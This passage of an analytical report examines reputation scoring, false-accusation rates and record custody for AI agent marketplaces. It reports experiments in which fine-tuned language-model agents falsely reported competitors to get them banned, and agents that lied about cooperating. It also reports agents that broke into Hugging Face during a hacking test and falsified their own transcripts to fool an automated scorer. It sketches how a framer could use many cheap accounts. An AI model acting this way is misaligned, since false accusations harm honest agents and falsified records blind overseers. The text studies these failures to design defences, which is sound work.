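A hard filter can be especially unfair to an honest agent. Suppose every buyer requires a composite score of only 0.5 or more, which an unrated newcomer meets. If a rival then gives the newcomer one false rating of 0, its score falls to 0.458 and climbs back toward 0.5 without reaching it. Nobody deals with the newcomer, so nobody rates it again, and a drop of about 0.04 excludes it indefinitely.

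### When a lower score is a punishment

Many people reject the distinction between forecasting and punishing because, if everyone acts on a score, an agent loses trade when the judge lowers it, whether the judge calls that a forecast or a punishment. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* cites studies which found that online buyers respond to sellers' reputations. A seller that loses half its income because of a low score is no better off than one that loses the same amount to a fine.

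Some designers intend reputation to work this way. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents whose neighbours give them reputations between 0 and 1. Each agent learns from a reward equal to its earnings in the game multiplied by

b + (1 − b) × P,

where P is its reputation and b is the share of the reward that reputation can't affect. If b is 0.5, a fall in reputation from 1 to 0.6 cuts the agent's reward by 20%. The neighbours can lower an agent's reputation gradually, but each reduction is a penalty meant to change its behaviour.

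Defenders of forecasting can reply that a buyer who avoids a risky seller is protecting itself, and that a platform that waited for proof would be hiding useful information. They can add that a small change in score should produce only a small change in trade, but that depends on how buyers choose. Suppose two sellers each have ten fresh perfect ratings and a composite score of 0.82, and a rival gives one of them a false 0, which lowers its score to 0.77. If buyers choose in proportion to score, the framed seller still gets 48% of the trade. If every buyer's agent picks the highest score, the framed seller gets no trade, and its score then decays while its competitor keeps earning new ratings.

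A platform that calls its scores forecasts still needs a standard of evidence, and should set it according to what buyers do with the scores. It can publish a score based on weak evidence if buyers respond by holding a payment or placing a smaller first order. If most buyers use the same cut-off, moving a seller below it is effectively a suspension and should require as much evidence. AI buyers make a shared cut-off more likely, since thousands of them may run the same software with the same default filter.

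The sanction also has to be reversible in practice. A platform can release a held payment as soon as the seller delivers, much as a node in PeerReview can end its "suspected" status by answering, but it can't restore the sales that the seller lost while its score was low. Cairn's developers found that a program that has stored an old score won't reflect any recovery until the next rating arrives, because Cairn applies the decay when someone reads the score but saves it only when someone submits a rating. They recommend reading the score again before acting on it. Cairn also keeps every rating in a permanent log, so a cautious buyer can still find an old accusation after its weight has faded.

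### How private judgements drift apart

Cairn gives all its readers the same score, but on ERC-8004 and in RepuNet each agent forms its own opinion. Small mistakes can then spread in a way that a single judge's mistakes do not. Biologists and game theorists study this in models of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others.

The usual model is the donation game. In each round, a randomly chosen donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to provide a larger benefit to a randomly chosen recipient. Onlookers then update their opinion of the donor. In the 2000s, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight norms, now called the leading eight, that sustain cooperation when everyone agrees about who is good and who is bad. Under all of them, refusing to help a good recipient makes a donor bad, but a good donor may refuse to help a bad recipient and remain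 good.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, gave each player private opinions and let observers misread what they saw. Suppose all the agents follow the same norm and none tries to cheat, but agent A mistakes B's help for a refusal and decides that B is bad. A later refuses to help B and considers the refusal justified. Everyone else still thinks B is good, so they mark A as bad and refuse to help it. A considers itself good, so it marks the agents it sees refusing as bad too.

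In the main simulations, 50 players could follow one of the eight norms, always cooperate or always defect, and they tended to copy whoever was earning more. Helping cost 1 and gave the recipient 5. Onlookers saw 90% of acts and misread 5% of those they saw. With four of the norms, players followed the norm less than 1% of the time, and defectors took over. These norms give a bad player a good reputation for refusing to help another bad player, so defectors earned good reputations by refusing one another. Under a fifth norm, followers ended up considering everyone bad and helped nobody. Players followed the most robust norm, consistent standing, 89% of the time, but the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65% when Hilbe and colleagues varied the conditions.

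One remedy is a single judge. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that Ohtsuki and Iwasa in effect assumed a central authority that assigns every reputation. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since worked out which norms remain stable when such public judgements contain errors. A platform's AI judge could prevent the quarrel between A and the others by publishing one opinion of B, but if that opinion is wrong, everyone refuses to deal with B. Hilbe and colleagues suggest a less centralised remedy, in which agents share and discuss what they have seen.

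### Counting several acts before condemning

Private judges can also cooperate if they stop condemning agents for a single act. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the eight norms but replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with whole-number scores, which range from −5 to 5 in most simulations. An observer adds 1 to a donor's score for each act it approves of, subtracts 1 for each it disapproves of, and treats anyone with a score of 0 or more as good.

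If A has given B a score of 3 and then misreads one of B's good acts as bad, the score falls to 2, but A keeps helping B and no quarrel begins. B's next good act restores the score. A defector keeps losing points until its score is clearly bad. With 5% of observations wrong, three of the norms produced cooperation rates of nearly 90%, and the rates stayed above 80% when 10% were wrong. Schmid and colleagues also proved that when everyone follows the same norm, a group using scores is at least as likely to recover from a single disagreement as a group using labels, and recovers at least as fast on average.

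Scores didn't fix the four norms that let defectors earn good reputations from one another, which Schmid and colleagues call gullible. In the phone market, the equivalent would be a judge that raises a cheat's standing for cheating another cheat. Waiting for more evidence doesn't help when the judge misinterprets it.

A very long scale also harmed cooperation, which was highest with a scale shorter than −5 to 5. An agent that has reached 5 can defect six times before an observer who sees every act treats it as bad, and others lose by helping it until then. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds a similar drawback in a model where reputations and generosity vary smoothly. The less a reputation responds to behaviour, or the less agents respond to reputation, the more valuable help has to be, relative to what the helper gives up, for cooperation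 to remain stable. This applies directly to graded trust, which deliberately weakens both responses.

On the scale from −5 to 5, Schmid and colleagues could move the judge's threshold between good and bad anywhere from −2 to 4 with surprisingly little effect on cooperation. This is probably because scores cluster near the two ends when observers see 90% of what an agent does, so most thresholds in between separate the same agents. The threshold will matter much more for a judge with only two or three reports about a phone seller.

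Schmid's agents still made a yes-or-no decision about whether to help, so their success is better evidence for gathering several observations before a verdict than for sanctions that grow with suspicion. The observers' mistakes were also random. Someone framing an agent can repeat the same lie, and six false observations would lower a score from 5 to −1 just as six honest ones would.

Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, found that two observations can be enough to sustain cooperation. Under their rule, "look twice, forgive once", an observer judges an agent good if at least one of two observed acts was good. When followers of this rule competed with players who always cooperated or always defected, the rule could sustain cooperation above 99.8%, even when each player formed its opinions privately and actions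 and judgements each had a 2% error rate.

Observing an agent twice without forgiving any bad act was worse than observing it once. Suppose an honest agent looks bad in 4% of independent observations. A judge that requires two acts to both look good condemns it 7.8% of the time, while a judge that forgives one bad act condemns it 0.16% of the time. More observations therefore protect honest agents only if the judge also requires more bad evidence before condemning them. In the simulations, players evolved to forgive more when errors were common or helping required little sacrifice, and less when judgements were accurate or helping required a large sacrifice.

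Forgiveness has limits in this model too. A few forgiving players can't establish themselves among defectors, because some defectors gain good reputations and take help without returning it. Agents that cheat only some of the time are also a danger. If observers make no mistakes, an agent that cheats in one deal out of ten looks bad twice in a row only 1% of the time. Michel-Mata and colleagues report that players who cooperate at random with a fixed probability can invade a group whose members all use the same forgiving rule, although a mixture of forgiving and strict judges can keep them out.

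The post *Reputation or personal experience?* describes a related rule, in which simulated agents refuse to cooperate only when a partner has both a bad reputation and a history of defecting against them personally. Paired with a norm called Standing, this rule kept cooperation high despite substantial errors in both behaviour and reputation. Under such a rule, a seller would keep its satisfied regular customers even if a rival made false reports about it. But a known cheat could defraud every new buyer once, because new buyers have had no bad experience with it.

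## How often AI agents accuse falsely, and which reporting rules withstand it

Buyers can protect themselves from a known cheat by listening to agents who say it cheated them, as long as most of those agents really were cheated. In the invented market, the best rule depended on how often witnesses accused honest agents, but those rates were assumed. In two sets of experiments from 2026, language-model agents could report on one another, and the results give some idea of when such agents lie.

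### Agents that lie to remove a competitor

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt simulate three settings in which agents compete:

- In marketing, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer. An agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
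- In the chatbot setting, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- In fishing, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent may take up to 100 fish a round, and the remaining fish breed. If fewer than 100 remain, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The norms call for sustainable catches and honesty about them.

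Each simulation has equal numbers of good and bad agents and lasts up to 15 rounds. The researchers ran each version with 8 random seeds. Any agent may report another, and an agent that the system removes earns nothing from then on.

Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. They fine-tuned some (trained an existing model further) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned markets or reporting. The matching good agents had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone can't explain any difference between them. They used prompts to make the other bad agents. The mildest prompt was an instruction to win at all costs, the second added a hint about using enforcement to get rid of rivals, and the third was an explicit instruction to use the report tool for this.

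In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly false reports. Nobody had told them to lie, although every agent's instructions mentioned that a report might get its target banned. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would report a seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few threatened competitors in private messages or asked other agents to report a third party. Agents built on a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same training. False reports became more common as the bad training data increased from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, but not as the number of competitors grew.

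In fishing, the same kind of fine-tuned agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to what the accuser gains from a removal. Removing a rival in marketing frees up votes whether or not the rival was honest, but in fishing an agent that takes too many fish threatens everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent does best by reporting the real culprit. Visibility may also have contributed, since everyone in the fishing game can see what everyone else caught, while a marketing agent sees only the most popular posts. But agents told to win at all costs could see the catches too, and they still filed far more false reports in fishing than the fine-tuned agents did.

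These rates are not reliable estimates for a real market. A report counted as false if another language model, GPT-5-mini, had not flagged the accused as a violator. GPT-5-mini missed between 20% and 24% of the violators that a more expensive AI judge identified, so some of the "false" reports were probably true. These misses are unlikely to explain the whole gap between good and bad agents, since they affect reports from both. Prompts also influenced how often agents reported. Chatbot agents rarely reported anyone in early trials, so the researchers added a reminder to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. The experiments do show that a model can start making false accusations without being asked to, after training unrelated to accusations.

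### Five rules for acting on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compare five reporting rules. The simplest, Naive, removes any agent that someone reports. When the bad agents were fine-tuned, Naive removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings. In the fishing setting, agents told to win at all costs reported others so freely that Naive removed most of the population within three rounds.

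The Checked rule sends each report to a verifier, the very small language model Qwen3-0.6B. The verifier reads the norms, the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason, and returns 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a 1 removes the accused. This filters out many invented complaints, but a liar whose report fails can try again in the next round.

Backfire works like Checked, except that it removes the reporter when the report fails. This removes persistent liars quickly, but it also removes an honest reporter after a single mistake, even if the mistake was the verifier's. Since only a 1 counts as a valid report, Backfire apparently removes the reporter even when the verifier is unsure.

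RepVote keeps a record of how reliable each reporter has been. A reporter's reliability is

ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f the number that failed. A newcomer has a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a running total of suspicion against the accused, and the verifier examines the accused once that total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, but one from an agent with a poor record is not. After the check, RepVote updates everyone who contributed a report and sets the total back to zero.

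A liar can get round this by mixing true reports with false ones. EscRepVote, the fifth rule, makes each further failure cost more. The first failed report adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9, so that

ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + 3 × f(f + 1)/2).

The table shows results for a reporter half of whose reports are false, assuming that the verifier always judges them correctly. The middle column shows a version in which every failure adds 3.

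| Reports filed | RepVote | Every failure adds 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Under RepVote, two such reporters can trigger checks together indefinitely, and a reporter that lies only a third of the time can do so alone. If every failure counted as three, a reporter could sustain about one lie in seven. Under EscRepVote, no fixed share of lies is sustainable, because each failure takes more successful reports to offset. To return to a score of 2/3, a reporter needs 6 successful reports after one failure, 18 after two and 36 after three. A liar who files 300 reports without ever falling below 2/3 can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only 9 under EscRepVote.

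The formula treats honest mistakes the same way. If a reporter is right nine times out of ten, its reliability falls below 2/3 at about its thirtieth report and reaches 0.36 by its hundredth. This hardly matters in a game of 15 rounds, but in a permanent market it would slowly silence the most active honest reporters. A platform could let old failures expire, as Cairn lets old ratings fade, but liars' failures would expire too.

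### How well the rules worked

For each rule, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the cumulative share of violators removed against the cumulative share of compliant agents removed, round by round. They divided the area under this path by the area under the path of a rule that removes both groups at the same rate. The result is the normalised AUC (area under the curve), where 1 is no better than chance. If the path runs straight to a point where the rule has removed 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents, the value is 3, which is also the likelihood ratio of a removal.

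| Setting and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
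| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

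EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 rows, and its worst value was 1.77. It used less verifier compute than Checked in 8 rows. Naive did worse than chance in 5 rows.

Backfire had both the second-highest value in the table, 6.83, and the lowest, 0.72. Ye and Steinhardt explain that it removes more bad agents the more they lie, but still removes good agents whenever they or the verifier make a mistake. Differences in lying can't fully explain the gap, because the fine-tuned chatbot agents, against which Backfire scored 0.72, lied about as often as the agents given a hint, against which it scored 5.80. The good agents in those two rows also differed, since one group was fine-tuned and the other had a friendly prompt, and one group may have made more mistakes. The scoring may also affect the result. An agent counts as a violator only if it breaks the norms of its setting, and none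 of the marketing norms mentions false reports, so removing an agent that makes false reports but writes honest adverts may count as an error.

Small differences in the table mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with only 4 seeds, its value went from 2.76 to 3.40 against fine-tuned marketers and from 3.93 to 3.13 against chatbots told to win. EscRepVote's steadiness across the rows is better evidence in its favour than its lead in any one row.

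The tests were also easier than a real market. Nobody tried to fool the verifier, although it reads the reporter's stated reason, which a liar could write to mislead it. Every agent stayed either good or bad throughout, and no new agents joined. The agents' instructions said that a report might get its target banned, but not that a failed report could harm the reporter. The experiments therefore test how well the rules filter out lies, but provide much less evidence about whether a known penalty would deter agents from lying.

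### Gossip without a verifier

Agents can also warn one another without sending reports to a platform. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Shuhui Zhu and colleagues present ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network). After each encounter, the agent on the receiving end publishes a message about what the other agent did, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent can read every message, and nobody checks them.

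The main test was a donation game with nine agents, in which helping cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 5. No two agents met twice, so none could repay a favour directly. The instructions told agents to care only about their own long-term earnings and said the game had no fixed end. The four reasoning models never helped without gossip, but with it they helped 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

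Lying brings little benefit in this game. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation by using a strategy in which agents treat a recipient according to what others say about it, so the recipient's own reports about donors don't affect its earnings. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains votes when a rival disappears. ALIGN's main results therefore show that agents use gossip well when they have little reason to abuse it.

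Zhu and colleagues also added malicious agents. In one test, a single agent always defected and said nothing. The others helped it less as it met more agents and criticism of it accumulated. In a second test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the models tested, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted it when the two conflicted. The comparison of earnings doesn't show how many honest agents lost help because of the false criticism, and two liars are a much smaller threat than a population in which half the agents are bad.

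Even ordinary agents sometimes published false gossip. An agent running on Qwen3 received a donation from an agent called Jack, then announced that Jack had defected and advised everyone to stop cooperating with him. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a defector for cooperating. Neither had an obvious motive, so these look more like errors than attempts to frame anyone, but the false accusation harms Jack's reputation either way. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* calls for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion in its general-audience summary.

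A further experiment let donors report on themselves as well, so the accused could contradict a single witness. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode still cooperated every time and reported every act honestly. Compared with the original game, cooperation fell from 69% to 0% for Qwen3, from 73% to 22% for Kimi-K2 and from 94% to 15% for LLaMA 4 Maverick. These three models also often claimed to have cooperated when they hadn't. One Qwen3 agent reasoned that its victim would contradict it, but that others might not know which of them to believe. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation across most models, which is true of five of the eight.

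### When two reports count as two

A second witness could break such a deadlock, if the second report doesn't just repeat the first. A judge could easily miss the difference. In an example from ALIGN, an agent called Luke criticised "Max's repeated defection, including in this round". Luke had never met Max before, so he had witnessed only one defection and could only have known about the earlier ones from the public log. A judge that takes "repeated" as something Luke saw, and adds his message to the earlier complaints, counts those complaints twice.

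A platform can't directly observe whether two reports are independent, but it can check whether the accounts that filed them have the same owner, run on the same model, or saw each other's complaints before filing. It can also check whether the reports describe different deals. Keeping reports sealed until a deadline would prevent simple copying. Ye and Steinhardt's agents couldn't see each other's reports, but could still arrange a joint complaint by private message.

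A judge that is unsure whether two reports are independent can put a number on the doubt. Suppose each witness reports a defector with probability 0.8 and an honest agent with probability 0.02, as in the market where framing is rare. Let c be the probability that one owner controls all the accounts and files the same report from each. If n accounts could have reported and all n did, the likelihood ratio is

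(c × 0.8 + (1 − c) × 0.8ⁿ) / (c × 0.02 + (1 − c) × 0.02ⁿ).

If c is 10%, the ratio for two reports falls from 1,600 to 278, which is still above the required 190. Once c passes about 16%, two reports are no longer enough.

Adding more accounts then makes unanimous reports weaker evidence. With c at 10%, the ratio is 224 for four unanimous reports and 88 for ten. Ten independent witnesses to a real defection would all report it only 11% of the time, so complete agreement among ten accounts suggests a common owner. A judge should therefore become more suspicious of the accounts when they all complain at once.

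### Why cheap identities defeat counting

EscRepVote penalizes a second false report more heavily than the first, but only if both come from the same account. After one failed report, a new account's reliability drops from 2/3 to 1/3, and it takes six successful reports to return to 2/3. A new account starts at 2/3 immediately. An agent trying to frame an honest rival can therefore avoid the heavier penalties by using a new account for each report, and each report triggers another check of the rival. If the verifier wrongly condemns an honest agent in 2% of checks, and its errors are independent, 35 accounts give the false accuser about an even chance of success.

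The platform could trust newcomers less. If they started at 1/3 under RepVote, with ρ = (1 + v)/(3 + v + f), two newcomers together could trigger a check, and an account would need three successful reports before it could trigger one alone. A buyer cheated on its first day would then need another account's report to trigger a check. A patient framer could still build up an account's record by reporting violations that its own spare accounts had staged.

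Charging for accounts works better against framing, but honest agents must pay too. If a false conviction is worth $10 to a rival and the judge requires four reports, each account must cost more than $2.50 to make the scheme unprofitable. Feedback on the ERC-8004 registry costs a few cents at most. Reporting deposits raise the price only for agents that report, but they have the drawbacks already described. A platform could count owners instead of accounts, much as PeerReview assumes that every key belongs to one lasting identity. It would then have to verify who the owners are, which may be the hardest part of running an open market.

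### What follows for each view

Anyone who sets the standard by how bad each error is should want stronger evidence than these rules provide. If EscRepVote's paths were roughly straight, its values of 1.77 to 4.47 are likelihood ratios. With half the population in violation, an agent it removed would be a real violator between 64% and 82% of the time, well short of 91%. A platform could accept that only if it considered a false conviction at most about two to four times as bad as a missed detection. The formula for weighing the two errors also needs a separate estimate of false reports for each market, and the contrast between marketing and fishing suggests asking first who gains when an agent is removed.

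Defenders of proof can cite Naive to show what happens when a judge convicts on a bare accusation. But their standard would have caught few of the misleading adverts, because an exaggerated claim about a product leaves no contradictory signatures. They might accept a compromise in which a report can start an investigation but never counts towards a conviction. Checked and the reputation rules already come close to this, but to follow it fully, the verifier would have to stop reading the reporter's stated reason.

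For those who choose a standard by the behaviour it produces, Backfire is a reason to avoid harsh penalties for every failed report. Lowering the reporter's credibility worked more reliably, although nobody has yet shown that agents lie less when they know this will happen. Reducing what a reporter gains from a removal may help more. If a platform kept reporters from taking over an accused seller's customers, a false report would earn them less, and the market would be a little more like the fishery.

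EscRepVote also lends some support to trusting by degrees, but it does this only with accusers and removes the accused outright. Ye and Steinhardt suggest slowing down or temporarily suspending an accused agent, which they expect to harm honest agents less but also to deter less. ALIGN's agents withdrew help gradually and coped with two liars. Cairn's scores failed when slanderers approached half the population, which is the share of bad agents in all of Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. EscRepVote still did better than chance there, probably because its verifier examined what the accused had done rather than what others said about it.

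## Whether the records of AI agents can be trusted as evidence

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the verifier could compare an accusation with what the accused agent had done, because the simulation produced the record. A real platform first has to establish a record's chain of custody, which covers who created the record, who has held it since, who could have changed it, and how a change would show.

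Suppose the judge receives a log in which the seller accepts $200 for the phone and later accepts $210. If the seller's agent wrote the log and its owner stored it, the owner could have deleted the first acceptance, and without a second copy nobody would notice. But the owner has no reason to invent an acceptance, so the log is stronger evidence when it incriminates the seller than when it clears the seller. A log supplied by the first buyer is stronger evidence when it clears the seller. Neither trader can easily alter the platform's own log, but an employee or an intruder could, and a platform that also sells phones might want to get rid of a competitor.

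### What American courts require

United States federal courts treat a record's authenticity and its truth as separate questions. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. This standard is easy to meet, and the other side can still argue that the contents are false. For computer output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party meet the standard by showing that the system produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability.

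Since 2017, courts have been able to accept a written certificate from a qualified person in place of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, if the person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, and the person usually certifies that the copy has the same hash as the original. In the phone case, an engineer at the platform could certify the log under Rule 902(13) and a copy of it under Rule 902(14). Matching hashes would show that the copy is exact, but not that the original log was right.

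In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), explains that a party might use Rule 902(13) to introduce an AI system's conclusions without calling an expert, and nobody can cross-examine the system. Proposed Rule 707 would address this gap by applying the reliability tests for expert testimony to such conclusions. It would probably not cover a plain log of accepted offers, but it could cover an AI system's opinion, based on that log, that the seller had cheated.

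The committee declined to recommend Rule 707 in May 2026 and revised the draft for further study. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts invited to a meeting on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary output of software. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported in early November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for at least three years.

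The same committee has considered a rule for deepfakes, fabricated recordings or images that look genuine. According to Baker Botts, the draft would first require the party challenging the evidence to show signs of AI fabrication. The party offering the evidence would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 sets. The committee appears divided, perhaps because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had ever faced such a challenge.

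National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the objection to Rule 707 that expert witnesses cost too much for poorer litigants. The objection is much stronger in a dispute over a $200 phone. A platform can't call an expert for every such dispute, so it has to make its records trustworthy beforehand.

### How custody limits what a record can prove

However plainly a record shows a defection, the chance that someone falsified it limits its strength as evidence. Let e be the probability that an innocent agent has an incriminating record because someone falsified it. The record's likelihood ratio is

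P(record | defected) / P(record | innocent).

The top of this fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The bottom is at least e, because an innocent agent has such a record whenever someone falsifies one. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/e.

The table shows what this means when 5% of agents are defectors, as in the invented market.

| Chance of a falsified record against an innocent agent (e) | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest possible probability of defection |
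|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 84% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 98% |

The odds before the judge sees the record are 1 to 19. If e is 0.05, an incriminating log raises them to 20 to 19 at most, so the accused is about as likely to be innocent as guilty. If e is 0.001, the log can raise the odds to 1,000 to 19. A threshold of 0.91 requires a likelihood ratio of 190, so e must be no higher than about 1 in 190. If e is higher, the log alone can't justify a conviction, and neither can a longer or more detailed log from the same source.

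The cap assumes that every defector leaves an incriminating record. If only 30% do, the ratio is at most 0.3/e, so e must be below about 1 in 630. The same limit applied to false proof in the invented market.

A complaint that arrives with an incriminating record may add nothing, because the same source may have produced both. Suppose that someone falsifies the records of 1 honest agent in 1,000 and then reports every agent they have framed. An honest agent then has both a report and an incriminating record with probability at least 0.001, and a defector has both with probability at most 0.8, so the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 800. In the market where framing is rare, a report alone has a ratio of 40, and a judge who wrongly treated the report and the record as independent might multiply this by the record's ratio of 1,000 to get 40,000.

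Records from separate custodians can raise the cap. Suppose the platform and a payment company each hold a record, and e is 0.05 for each. If nobody can tamper with both records and the falsifications are independent, the probability that both falsely incriminate an innocent agent is 0.0025, so the cap rises from 20 to 400. That is enough to meet a threshold of 0.91. If one intruder can reach both systems and changes both records together, the cap stays at 20.

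The platform also has to estimate e, which it could do by comparing the logs of agents it knows to be honest with copies held elsewhere. If it checks n independent cases and finds no falsified log, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. It would need about 570 checks with no falsified log to support an upper limit of 1 in 190, and about 3,000 to support 1 in 1,000. Such checks can miss a falsification that also changed the copy, and a rate measured while rivals had little to gain may rise when they have more to gain.

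### Agents that altered their own records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of about 1,300 transcripts, or at least 96. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

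Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They wanted an automated scorer to count their work as an honest success, and they wrongly thought it would read their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the transcripts. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always meant to fool the scorer, not a person. The investigators found no agent that had managed to erase its earlier activity, but they couldn't rule it out, and they might have missed subtler falsifications.

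These agents were concealing their own conduct rather than framing anyone, so the 7% is not an estimate of e. Their concealment matters first for missed detections, because it makes a clean record weaker evidence of innocence. Suppose a defector produces a clean record with probability q. A clean record is then at least q times as probable for a defector as for an honest agent, so it can't divide the odds of defection by more than 1/q. If q is 0.1 and other evidence puts the odds at 10 to 1, a clean record can reduce them only to 1 to 1. The 7% doesn't measure q either, since the agents were testing a technique and had not hidden a whole offence.

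The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the transcripts. OpenAI's systems produced them, and the company stored them and chose which ones to provide. Wijk and colleagues could ask for more but had no direct access to the underlying systems. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

Wijk and colleagues checked their collection of transcripts for gaps by comparing it with a shared message board, which OpenAI had not authorised, where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and the collection held a little over 90% of the activity.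 A marketplace could run the same test by sampling sales from its payment records and looking for each one in the sellers' logs. This would reveal missing entries, but not a falsehood that appears in both places.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had AI assistants built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The assistants made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were summarising. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that the assistants lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed a lie. A judge that relies on an AI summary of a log should therefore treat the summary as testimony, even if the log itself is secure.

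### What seals and receipts prove

Sealing a record as soon as possible makes later changes visible. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a layered system for doing this, which starts with a hash chain like PeerReview's. The recorder then groups entries into batches and computes a single fingerprint for each batch, called a Merkle root. It combines this with the previous batch's fingerprint and publishes the result on a blockchain that the agent's operator doesn't control, a step called anchoring. Anyone with an entry and a short proof can confirm that the entry belongs to an anchored batch.

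The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions and counted how often each version of the system noticed:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second, conflicting log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

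The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its fingerprint. It also did not detect the second log, because each version was internally consistent. With only ten attempts at each kind of tampering, the test mainly confirms that the design works as intended and doesn't show how well the system would withstand a determined attacker.

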